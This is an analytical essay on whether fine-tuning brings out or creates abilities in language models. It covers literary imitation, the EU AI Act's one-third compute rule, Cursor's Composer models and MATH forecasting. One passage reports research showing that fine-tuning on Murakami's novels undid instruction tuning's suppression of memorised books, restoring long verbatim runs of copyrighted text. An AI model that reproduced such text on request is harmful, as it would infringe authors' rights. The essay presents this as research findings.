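Two results fit this explanation. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the tuned ones. The experts' judgements of style and quality were also more closely correlated for the prompted models (0.64) than for the tuned ones (0.39), as we would expect if the same artificial habits had lowered both.

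The researchers also measured the share of each excerpt's words that belonged to clichés. Experts tended to reject prompted excerpts that Pangram rated as more obviously artificial, and clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of that tendency. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced the artificial habits rather than just disguising them. But even for the prompted models, clichés and two other measured features together accounted for only about a quarter of the tendency, so the experts were mostly reacting to something else.

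A fall in clichés also doesn't show that the model had the better style before tuning, because a model that had just learned to write like Junot Díaz would also stop writing like ChatGPT. The researchers also had ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the tuned models' excerpts, and they regenerated the few that omitted part of the scene or copied the author's words.

### What training on Murakami brings out

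Later research showed that fine-tuning on one novelist can bring out text by others. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial models on Murakami's books and tested how much of 51 books by 32 other authors the models would reproduce. They measured the share of a book's words that appeared in the models' output as part of a matching run of at least five words. For Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, GPT-4o's share rose from 6 percent to 72 percent after fine-tuning, and one run was 425 words long. Chance produces far fewer matches, with an average share of about 11 percent when the team compared books with text the tuned models had written for unrelated books.

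As in the held-out-facts test, the model must have stored Atwood's sentences before the fine-tuning, because Murakami's novels do not contain them. Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but computer-generated stories had very little effect. Liu and colleagues think the difference arose because Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pre-training data and the generated stories were not.

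They also tracked the stored text through the training stages of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The base model reproduced up to 92 percent of a book. Instruction tuning cut the figure to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Light training on fiction restored much of the text, so instruction tuning had hidden that text without removing it.

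This makes the elicitation account of the imitation study more plausible. Several of the same authors appear in both studies, and 80 of the 81 books that Liu and colleagues tested are in Books3 or Library Genesis, two large collections of pirated books. GPT-4o had probably learned from many of the 30 authors' books before anyone fine-tuned it on them. But reciting a novel and writing a new scene in the same style are different abilities, and a model could be good at only one of them.

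Recall could also have inflated the style scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues could keep the target passage out of the fine-tuning data, but they couldn't control what OpenAI used in pre-training. They checked the excerpts for copying and found little overlap. Even so, the tuned model's imitation of Díaz shares the words "is a bad-ass salcedense who doesn't believe in" with his original (a *salcedense* is someone from Salcedo in the Dominican Republic). The summary of the scene may have supplied part of the phrase, since a human writer also used the first half. If the model remembered the rest, it would have seemed closer to Díaz's style without being better at imitating him.

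### Twenty samples or whole books

One argument that fine-tuning created a new ability is that the tuned models had much more text to learn from than the prompted models. If the 20 samples in the prompt were about as long as the excerpts the models had to write, they came to at most 9,000 words. Even the author with the fewest books supplied more than ten times as much. The improvement could have come from the extra text or from the change in method. An author's way of ending a scene or shifting between languages may not be clear from 20 samples.

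The main comparison also changes the models and authors. The prompting results combine three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuning results come from GPT-4o and 30 authors. The choice of authors does not explain the improvement, because readers also chose the AI's writing more often after fine-tuning for the 30 authors who appeared in both conditions. With both groups of readers combined, the AI's share of choices for these authors rose by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality.

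Giving an untuned model the author's complete books in its prompt would bring the information it has closer to what the tuned model had. If experts then liked its excerpts as much as the tuned model's, the extra text would explain the improvement and the training would have been unnecessary. If experts still disliked its excerpts, the cause might be habits from chat training, which a longer prompt may not remove.

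Researchers could separate those habits from knowledge of the author by fine-tuning GPT-4o on other novelists and then giving it the usual 20 samples of Díaz. That training could remove the chat assistant's voice but would teach the model nothing about Díaz. Good imitations would be strong evidence that the model already had the ability, and the results with Murakami's books make this outcome plausible. Poor imitations would suggest that the model needed to train on Díaz's own books, whether to learn his style or to recall it.

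A further control would use authors who first published after the model's pre-training data ended. If a tuned model imitated them as well as it imitates Díaz, it must have learned their particular styles from the fine-tuning data, although its general skill at writing fiction could still predate fine-tuning. Tulathimutte only partly meets this condition. The email scene comes from his *Rejection*, published in September 2024, after OpenAI released GPT-4o. But his first book was much older, and magazines had already published some of the stories in *Rejection*.

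Without these controls, elicitation explains the gain in quality better than the gain in style. Removing the chat assistant's habits could make almost any excerpt read better, whoever the author was. The gain in style was much larger, as one would expect if the models had also learned something specific from each author's books, or recalled it.

### The writers in the baseline

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) is a follow-up that appears to describe the same experiment, with 131 general readers instead of 516, so it is not an independent replication. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 percent of cases when the models were prompted, and the AI's in 62 percent after fine-tuning. These figures differ somewhat from the percentages implied by the earlier paper's odds ratios, perhaps because the two papers count the judgements differently.

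In the follow-up, general readers mostly explained their preferences in terms of flow, clarity and organisation, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and how well an excerpt conveyed a character's inner life. The two groups apparently judged quality by different criteria, which may be why prompted models could satisfy one group but not the other. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI writing. Many no longer felt confident they could tell good AI writing from human writing.

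All but one of the 28 writers had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing. They were between 25 and 35, and several have since won major fellowships or book contracts. They are a demanding baseline for short imitations, but they were working in someone else's style. The results don't show that a tuned model writes better than these writers do in their own voices, or better than the authors it imitates.

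The task also left out much of what a novelist does. Both the writers and the models worked from a summary of what happened in the scene, so neither had to invent a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models of the time could not keep a story coherent over thousands of words without human help. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o better than trained writers at imitating an author for a page, which is a much narrower ability than writing a novel.

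## A legal line: one third of the original compute

Under European Union guidance, a company that retrains another company's AI model takes on legal duties for the result mainly if the retraining used more than a third as much compute as the original training. Most fine-tuning uses far less than that, but at least one company now uses several times as much compute for further training as went into its base model.

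### The test behind the threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document how they trained the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn an existing model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider.

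Under Section 3.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. Systemic risk means the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. The Commission cites similar guidance on ordinary products, under which an overhaul meant to change a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product.

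The Commission's "indicative criterion" for applying the test is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It expects that much training to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of data. For the most capable models, it also expects the risks to change in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It offers no calculation to justify a third rather than a tenth or a half.

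For next-token training of a whole model, the criterion amounts to a third of the original number of tokens. An outside company would have to train DeepSeek-V3 on about 4.9 trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same text takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed limit would have treated those who modify large models differently from those who modify small ones.

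A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model is officially classed as posing systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new model, reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The one-third rule appears not to have changed in its first year. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to the rule in its summary of the amendments. In late August, the Commission still had the 2025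 guidelines on its website.

### What counts towards the third

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces it with one of two fixed amounts. The threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. In the Commission's text, these thresholds apply only when the original compute is unknown, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents them as the general thresholds.

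The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. The extra training for every Minerva model used less than a third of PaLM's compute. For the largest, it took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which was only 3 percent of the original training compute but two and a half times the fallback limit. An outside company that did the same training without knowing PaLM's compute would have exceeded that limit. The smallest Minerva's extra training used 21 percent of the original compute but only a quarter of the fallback limit.

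An annex to the guidelines explains which compute to count. For models without systemic risk, developers count the compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. For models with systemic risk, they must also count the compute that produced any private synthetic data. If they generate 100 solutions and train on the best 10, they count the compute used to generate all 100.

They do not have to count the compute used to train a teacher model in either case. For example, Gemini generated the solutions used to fine-tune s1, but the compute used to train Gemini would not count towards the modification, even if the new ability came from Gemini.

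The measurement is also imprecise, because the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent. A company that estimates its modification at 30 percent of the original compute might have used 39 percent, which is above the one-third line.

### The same training by the original developer

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the provider modifies the model. Under Section 2.2 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes anything the provider later does to the model or pays others to do. The provider must keep its documents up to date, but its further training, however extensive, does not create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the final guidelines state this explicitly.

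Hugging Face mid-trained SmolLM3 on 40 percent as many tokens as it used for pre-training. Because Hugging Face did both, the result is legally one model. If another company had done the same mid-training, it would have crossed the one-third line and become a provider, even though the two models could be identical.

It isn't always clear who modified a model. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on novels, they chose the training data, but the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. The European Commission says such cases need individual assessment and that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes separate answers from the EU's AI Office, which also link responsibility to the extent of the modification and to control over the resulting system.

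### Small changes with large effects

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Davidson and colleagues had already found that compute is a poor guide to how much a modification improves a model. Their 2023 survey introduced a measure called compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C(equivalent) / C(original)

C(original) is the compute used to train the model, and C(equivalent) is the compute a larger training run alone would have needed to reach the improved score. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50 percent, and fine-tuning raises its score to 60 percent. If a similar model would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to score 60 percent without fine-tuning, the gain is 5.

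Many of the techniques in the survey had gains of more than 5, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original compute. Spending a third of the original compute on more of the same pre-training would give a gain of only 1.33. A modification far below the legal line can therefore raise a model's scores more than one that crosses it.

These estimates come from older models and depend heavily on the test. For instance, InstructGPT's tuning greatly improved instruction following but not performance on many other language tests, and a single number would not show that difference.

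The s1 model is a more recent example, and the Commission's own method gives a rough figure for its cost. The annex estimates training compute as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of processors, L is the training time in seconds, H is each processor's peak speed and U is the share of that speed actually used. Training s1 took 16 processors 26 minutes, or 1,560 seconds. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 percent. With those values,

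C = 16 × 1,560 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Even the lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 2,700 times as high. Yet this training nearly doubled the model's AIME score.

Under the guidelines, the compute criterion is only indicative and every case needs its own assessment, so one could argue about whether a better score on 30 mathematics problems is a significant change in capabilities. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it specifies as using more than a third of the original compute. In practice, a company that made a change like the one to s1 would almost certainly not become a provider.

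Training can also use a lot of compute and have little effect. Shao and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on extra general text, and its MATH score barely changed. By the usual estimate, this training took about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 250 times as much as fine-tuning s1. The models and tests were different, so the ratio doesn't measure efficiency.

### Further training that outweighs the base

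In July 2025, the Commission expected few modifications to meet its criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Within seven months, a company announced a model whose further training had used more compute than its pre-training.

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trained Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20 on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model.

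Composer 2 followed in March 2026. After users noticed references to Kimi in the product, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base (0.75/0.25).

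The next version started from the same Kimi checkpoint but trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor says on its website that 85 percent of the total compute went into additional training, about 5.7 times the compute used to train the base model. The table compares these figures with the estimates for earlier reasoning models.

| Model | Further training as a share of base compute |
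|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (reinforcement learning only) | under 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning only) | about 20% |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% |
| Composer 2 | about 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% |

The three highest figures are one company's statements about its own products, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. It is also unclear how Cursor counted compute. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate attempts, some of which might not count as directly contributing to changes in the parameters. But even if only a little over a ninth of Cursor's extra compute for Composer 2 counted, that portion would still exceed a third of the compute used for Kimi K2.5.

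By the Commission's criterion, Cursor would therefore be the provider of Composer 2 if the model counts as general-purpose. That classification could be disputed. The Commission treats code as a kind of text, but it excludes models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks competently, and Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding.

Heavy retraining could also push a model into the class with systemic risk. A company that builds on existing weights has to count the compute that trained them toward its cumulative total. If it started from a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and added three times as much, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

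### What Cursor's training added

Composer 2 is much better than its base model, Kimi K2.5, on two of three programming tests. For its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor ran both models in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The table also includes the scores Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
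|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | not reported | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of bugs and other issues from public software projects, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 could apparently already solve nearly as many of these problems under conditions that suited it. Much of the 8.6-point gain may have come from getting used to Cursor's tools, which is closer to elicitation than to learning new programming skills.

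The 25-point gain on CursorBench is harder to interpret. The benchmark's tasks come from Cursor engineers' working sessions and typically require changes to far more code, based on much shorter instructions. The gain may include new skills, but Cursor also trained Composer 2 in the test's harness, on tasks designed to resemble real sessions, so familiarity could have helped here too.

Cursor has some evidence that training created new ability. During reinforcement learning, the model's average score rose, and so did its best-of-K score, which counts only the best of several attempts. Cursor concludes that the training increased the range of problems the model could solve rather than only making existing solutions more frequent. This would differ from Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtook their trained versions when both had many attempts.

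The strength of this evidence depends on K, the number of attempts per problem. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model was still ahead at 128 attempts, and the base model caught up only at 256. We would therefore expect a rise in the best of a few attempts from elicitation as well as from a new ability. Cursor's comparison also begins after continued pre-training on code, so it doesn't show what the original Kimi K2.5 could have done with more attempts.

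The continued pre-training probably mattered too. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave versions of a Qwen coding model three different amounts of continued pre-training, then the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting Cursor's code earned higher rewards afterwards. As with Minerva, the continued pre-training could have taught the model new things, and the reinforcement learning could then have made it use them more reliably.

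The compute shares don't show how much each stage of training contributed to Composer 2's ability. Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the compute but scored 36 on CursorBench by itself, while a quarter of Composer 2's score is only about 15 points. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5, but we can't credit Cursor's training alone for that gain, because nobody has tried the same training on an untrained network.

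A legal rule that depended on where an ability came from would require experiments of this kind, and companies would often not know the answer until they had trained the model. Their test scores would also depend on the setup, as the 8-point difference between the two Kimi K2.5 results shows. Compute is much easier to use because a company can estimate it from its hardware and schedule before training begins, so it can usually find out in advance whether it will have a provider's duties.

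## The cases compared, and what they do to measured crossing speeds

A researcher studying a finished model can use the other four tests as well as compute, although nobody has run all of them on most models. The table gives the results so far.

| Case | Compute fraction | Data novelty | Information added | Reachability by sampling | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.2% for Flan-PaLM | Low for LIMA; Flan may overlap with the tests | Small: a 1,011-token prompt gave much of the effect | Not measured | Broad |
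| Minerva | 3% to 21% | New documents, mostly on familiar mathematics | Not measured | Not measured for PaLM | Good on altered problems and a new exam |
| Reasoning fine-tunes | Under 0.01% to about 20% | High if a stronger model wrote the solutions, low if the model practised on its own attempts | At most 208 bits for a gain on GSM8K | In one experiment, the base model caught up at 256 attempts | Broad for LIMO |
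| ARC puzzles | Not measured for o3 | Familiar format, new rule in each puzzle | Not measured | Not measured | Weak from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 |
| Literary imitation | Not measured; about 3 million tokens | Probably low, as pre-training likely included many of the books | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured for style |

### Where the tests disagree

Only the reasoning fine-tunes have a result for every test, and those results come from several different models. LIMO's light training and broad improvement suggest elicitation, but stronger models wrote many of its training solutions, which suggests creation. The compute and data novelty tests disagree here because training on a page of text takes the same compute whether or not the page contains an unfamiliar method.

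Minerva's compute fraction is misleading, because the largest model had the smallest fraction but received the most extra compute. Its generalisation is also hard to interpret. Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses in subjects such as solid-state chemistry and special relativity. The largest PaLM solved 7.1 percent of them, and the Minerva model built from it solved 17.6 percent. This gain outside competition mathematics is weaker evidence for elicitation than it would normally be, because more than half of the technical text came from research papers, which could have taught the model some of the science.

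On ARC, training on a puzzle's own examples adds almost no information, which looks like elicitation. But networks with no pre-training have matched the average human score, which suggests that training can create the ability. The two tests give different answers because each puzzle's rule is so short that teaching it takes few bits, even when it is new.

When the tests conflict, sampling deserves the most weight because it measures the base model directly. With the other tests, researchers mostly infer what the base model could do from the training that followed. But sampling has been informative mainly for reinforcement learning, and its result depends on the number of attempts.

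### How to time a crossing

These disagreements affect estimates of how fast AI crosses the human range. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, compiled histories of such crossings in individual tasks. Its method needs a low and a high human mark on the same test. The crossing time is

D = t(high) − t(low)

where each t is the date when AI first passed that mark.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) applies the method to a test in which a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. Five people took the test to set the low mark and scored between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81. The high mark was 94.9 percent, scored by the better of two people who had practised and learned many of the categories. A network called AlexNet scored 84.7 percent in 2012 and another scored 95.5 percent in 2015, so the crossing took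 three years.

Five volunteers are a weak basis for dating the crossing. If the low mark had been the best volunteer's 89 percent, AlexNet would not have reached it, and the measured crossing would probably have been even faster.

The early dates for Go are uncertain for a different reason. Early Go programs did not play in tournaments, so they had no ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses to estimate that programs were already better than beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017, which makes the crossing at least 30 years long. Chess took the longest of the tasks in the table, at around 50 years according to AI Impacts.

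| Task | Human range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Engineers built or trained most of these programs for a single task, so a program usually showed its ability soon after it acquired it. A general language model may have an ability for months before anyone brings it out. Each end of a crossing then has two possible dates: the release of the base model and the publication of the result. If fine-tuning elicited the ability at both ends, the crossing time becomes

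D′ = D + g(low) − g(high)

where g is the gap between the base model's release and the result. If the gaps are equal, they cancel and the crossing takes just as long as before. If only the earlier result came from elicitation, the crossing becomes longer. If only the later one did, it becomes shorter.

### From 40 to 90 percent on MATH

The scores of six students who tried 20 MATH problems set the low mark at 40 percent and the high mark at 90. Hendrycks and colleagues note that one of the two top scorers made only small arithmetic errors, and that an expert with enough time could in theory score 100. The high mark, which is the best score in a one-hour test, is therefore below what a person could achieve.

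Minerva, with majority voting, was the first model known to have passed 40 percent on the MATH test. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) dates its score of 50.3 percent to 30 June 2022 and PaLM to April of that year. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, helped create the test and has organised forecasts of AI performance on it.

The date when a model first passed 90 percent is less certain. The highest score in Hugging Face's *math benchmark test saturation*, a copy of a public list of results from 2022 to 2024, is 89.7 percent, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental in 2024. But the list lacks a 69.6 percent result that Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) treats as the record at the end of June 2023, so it may also lack an earlier model that passed 90 percent.

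The first score above 90 percent came between June 2023, when the record was still 69.6 percent, and early February 2025, by which time s1 had scored 92.6 percent and LIMO 94.8 percent on a set of 500 MATH problems. Epoch AI lists scores on MATH's hardest problems for three general models released between February and May 2024, and the best was 51 percent. Such models probably could not yet score 90 percent overall, though a specialised model might have. The best score on those hardest problems is now 98 percent.

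The table uses early February 2025 as the end of the crossing, so each duration is an upper limit.

| Model that marks the start | Date | Months to early February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, if it already had the ability | April 2022 | Up to 34 |
| Minerva, with majority voting | 30 June 2022 | 31 |
| GPT-4, with a single answer | March 2023 | 23 |

Dating the start to PaLM instead of Minerva adds at most 3 months to the 31-month crossing time, or about 10 percent. If a model passed 90 percent in mid-2024, the crossing took 24 months from Minerva or up to 27 months from PaLM. Either way, AI crossed this range in under three years, so settling whether Minerva's training was elicitation would barely change the measured speed.

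The scoring rule matters more. Minerva answered only 33.6 percent of the problems correctly without voting. On the Hugging Face list, no model passes 40 percent with a single sampled answer and no help from code until 2023, when GPT-4 scored 42.5. Requiring a single sampled answer would therefore shorten the crossing by about eight months. Comparing voted answers with the students' answers seems fair, because the model still submits only one answer to each problem. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva has a score of 64.9 percent on the same list, but that score counts a problem as solved if any of the model's five most common answers is right.

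Code complicates the comparison at the other end. One GPT-4 system scored 84.3 percent in 2023 by running programs, whereas the students had to calculate by hand. Many competition problems become much easier when a program can try every possible answer, so a high score with code doesn't show the same skill.

Elicitation may also have affected the date when a model first passed 90 percent. Both s1 and LIMO started from a Qwen model released in 2024. If their training only brought out an ability that model already had, the crossing also ended some months earlier. That would offset some or all of the three months added at the start.

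### A longer wait for literary imitation

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Seventeen months later, in October 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues published their finding that a fine-tuned version could outdo trained writers at imitation. The gap between PaLM and Minerva was less than three months.

The study had only one group of writers as its human baseline, so it gives a date for passing that baseline but not a crossing time. Suppose there were a second baseline of amateur writers, and that prompted models had begun to beat them in May 2023. The crossing from amateurs to trained writers would then have taken 29 months if fine-tuning created the ability, but only 12 if GPT-4o already had it at release.

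The two gaps differ partly because of who did the research. Google's own researchers turned PaLM into Minerva within months, while outside researchers had to decide to test GPT-4o on literary style, then recruit writers and publish the results. So a long gap doesn't mean that an ability was hard to bring out.

The base model's release date also may not be when AI first had the ability, because an older model might have had it too. Researchers could check by giving several generations of models the same fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues did this on a small scale when they fine-tuned an older Qwen model on LIMO's examples, and it did far worse than the newer one. The newer model must have had something the older one lacked that made the examples so effective. Fine-tuning GPT-4o's predecessors in the same way would give a better date for literary imitation than the release of GPT-4o alone.

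### How steep the jump was

The classification also changes how to interpret a sudden rise. The best published MATH score was 6.9 percent in March 2021 and 50.3 percent at the end of June 2022. Steinhardt puts the average rise at roughly 2.9 points a month, but almost the whole increase came at once, when Google released Minerva. The scores that Lewkowycz and colleagues report allow a rough breakdown of the increase.

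| Result | MATH score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Best published score before Minerva | 6.9% | |
| Largest PaLM, single answer | 8.8% | 1.9 |
| Largest Minerva, single answer | 33.6% | 24.8 |
| Largest Minerva, majority voting | 50.3% | 16.7 |

Voting, a form of elicitation, accounts for 38 percent of the increase, and the extra mathematical training accounts for 57 percent. These shares depend on the order of the steps, since voting might have added more or fewer points if someone had applied it to PaLM first.

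If the training mostly created new ability, then ability itself rose steeply, because the model learned a great deal of mathematics from 26 billion tokens. If the training mostly elicited existing ability, the record jumped when researchers found the right method, but the ability may have grown gradually through earlier models. To test for that gradual growth, researchers would have to give the older models the same mathematical training and the same number of votes as Minerva.

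The Minerva paper includes a small part of that comparison. It also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, which solved 19.1 percent of the problems with a single answer. The published record was still 6.9 percent, so general models were already at least 12 points better than the record suggested, because nobody had published a test of the newer ones. Better testing of public models would still have removed only part of the jump, since 19.1 percent is far below 50.3.

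### What the forecasters missed

In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict scores on the MATH benchmark. Its forecasters predicted 12.7 percent for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3 percent. They may have underestimated how quickly models would learn mathematics, or how much performance researchers could bring out with little effort.

The size of the error is partly due to chance, because Minerva appeared on the day the forecasts came due. Had they come due a day earlier, the published record would have been about 7 percent and the forecast would have looked too high. PaLM's own score of 8.8 percent was also below the forecast, so the forecasters had not badly underestimated what a larger general model would do by itself. However, davinci-002 was already about 6 points above their prediction.

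Most of the error came from the majority voting and mathematical training that Google added to PaLM. Majority voting added 16.7 points, or 44 percent of the 37.6-point error, so simple elicitation explains a large part of it. Mathematical training added more, and evidence from smaller models suggests that such training can create ability. The forecasters seem to have anticipated neither, and without samples from PaLM we can't say whether elicitation or newly created ability accounted for more of the error.

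Some evidence about specialised training was available when the forecasters made their predictions. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that pre-training on mathematics exercises enabled a model with 0.1 billion parameters to match a fine-tuned model 130 times larger. But the same paper also gave reason for pessimism, because its extrapolation implied that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40 percent. Minerva reached that score using voting and 62 billion parameters (about 6 × 10¹⁰), so the extrapolation was too high by 24 orders of magnitude.

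That extrapolation assumed that only model size would change. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that substantial progress would probably need new methods, which is roughly what happened. They also found that their models answered less accurately when asked to write out a solution first. By 2022, step-by-step working had become one of the standard ways to improve a large model's score, though a forecaster in 2021 could reasonably have concluded from the earlier result that it would help little. A method that fails to bring out an ability in one model may still work well on a later one.

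Forecasters adjusted unevenly after Minerva. In July 2022, Steinhardt gave a median forecast of 73 percent on MATH for June 2023, close to the actual 69.6 percent. His second review describes a tournament in which experienced general forecasters initially considered a score above 55 percent in 2024 very unlikely, which he attributes to their not having anticipated Minerva. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later confirmed that the participants had underestimated progress on MATH and two other language tests.

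More recent forecasts show that large errors are not inevitable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. But the forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from elicitation and how much from new learning, so an accurate forecast doesn't mean that forecasters understand that balance.

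### What existing models can still supply

That balance matters for predicting the next improvement. If a jump came from elicitation, other gains may be available from existing models with little extra compute, but their size is limited by what those models can already do.

Minerva provides a rough measure of such a limit. When the 62-billion-parameter version made 256 attempts at each problem, the share of problems for which it found a sound solution was about 25 percentage points higher than the share it solved by majority voting. A perfect method for choosing among its answers would have added those 25 points without further training. Steinhardt thought a gain of 8 points was easy to imagine. Researchers would have needed more attempts, or a way to make the model produce solutions it had not found in 256, to gain much more than 25 points.

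Gains from newly created ability are also limited, for example by the supply of suitable text. Steinhardt's group estimated that all of arXiv contained only about 10 billion words of mathematics, or some 20 billion tokens. Minerva's training data included 21 billion tokens from arXiv, which was probably most of what was there. Another model could not repeat Minerva's gain by training on several times as much of the same material. Developers would need to find other sources, clean the text better or generate new exercises.

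The 69.6 percent result a year later came from both kinds of improvement. OpenAI's researchers started from GPT-4, a stronger base model than PaLM, and trained it on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics. They then had the model write solutions to the MATH training problems, kept those with correct final answers and trained the model on them once. They intended this last round of training only to make the model put each step on a new line.

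Steinhardt estimated how much each change had contributed:

| Change since Minerva | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and training data | +4 points |
| Larger model | +5 points |
| More training data | +2 points |
| Training on the model's own correct solutions | +8 points |
| Less specialised mathematical text | −1 point |

The estimates total 18 points, slightly less than the actual increase of 19.3. On these figures, the base model accounts for 11 points and the supposedly cosmetic training for 8. Training on the model's own successes looks like elicitation, because the base model had already produced the solutions. But the 8 points are a guess, based partly on a similar method that raised another model's GSM8K score from 74 to 82 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI could compare versions of GPT-4 with and without that training.

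A forecaster in 2022 would have missed the gains from GPT-4's pre-training by considering only elicitation from existing models, and would have missed the 8 points that Steinhardt credits to a training step meant for formatting by considering only larger models and more data. Researchers can try new ways of sampling or fine-tuning an existing model within days, while gains from a new base model come only after a developer has collected the data and trained it.

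### One date or two

Researchers could avoid choosing a classification by reporting the base model's release date alongside the date of the result. For MATH, the start of the crossing would then be April to June 2022. For literary imitation, the date for passing trained writers would be May 2024 to October 2025. Readers could calculate the crossing time under either classification, and a wide interval would show where the choice matters.

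The earlier date is especially useful for safety. If fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability, anyone with the base model and suitable data might have been able to bring it out since the model's release. A developer that published the model's weights can't take them back from people who have copied them. The later date shows only when someone publicly demonstrated the ability.

A base model's release date is the earliest date at which people outside the company could have fine-tuned it, but that date doesn't show that the model already had the ability. If the training created the ability, only the date of the result shows when it appeared. Researchers who report both dates should also give their evidence that the training elicited an existing ability, such as the base model's pass@k scores.

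For many purposes, a single date is enough. A publisher that wanted convincing imitations of Han Kang in June 2024 could not have used an ability that nobody knew how to bring out of GPT-4o. A school worried about pupils using AI for their homework has little reason to care whether Minerva learned algebra in its first stage of training or its second. Both care about what a system can do, what it costs and when they can use it.

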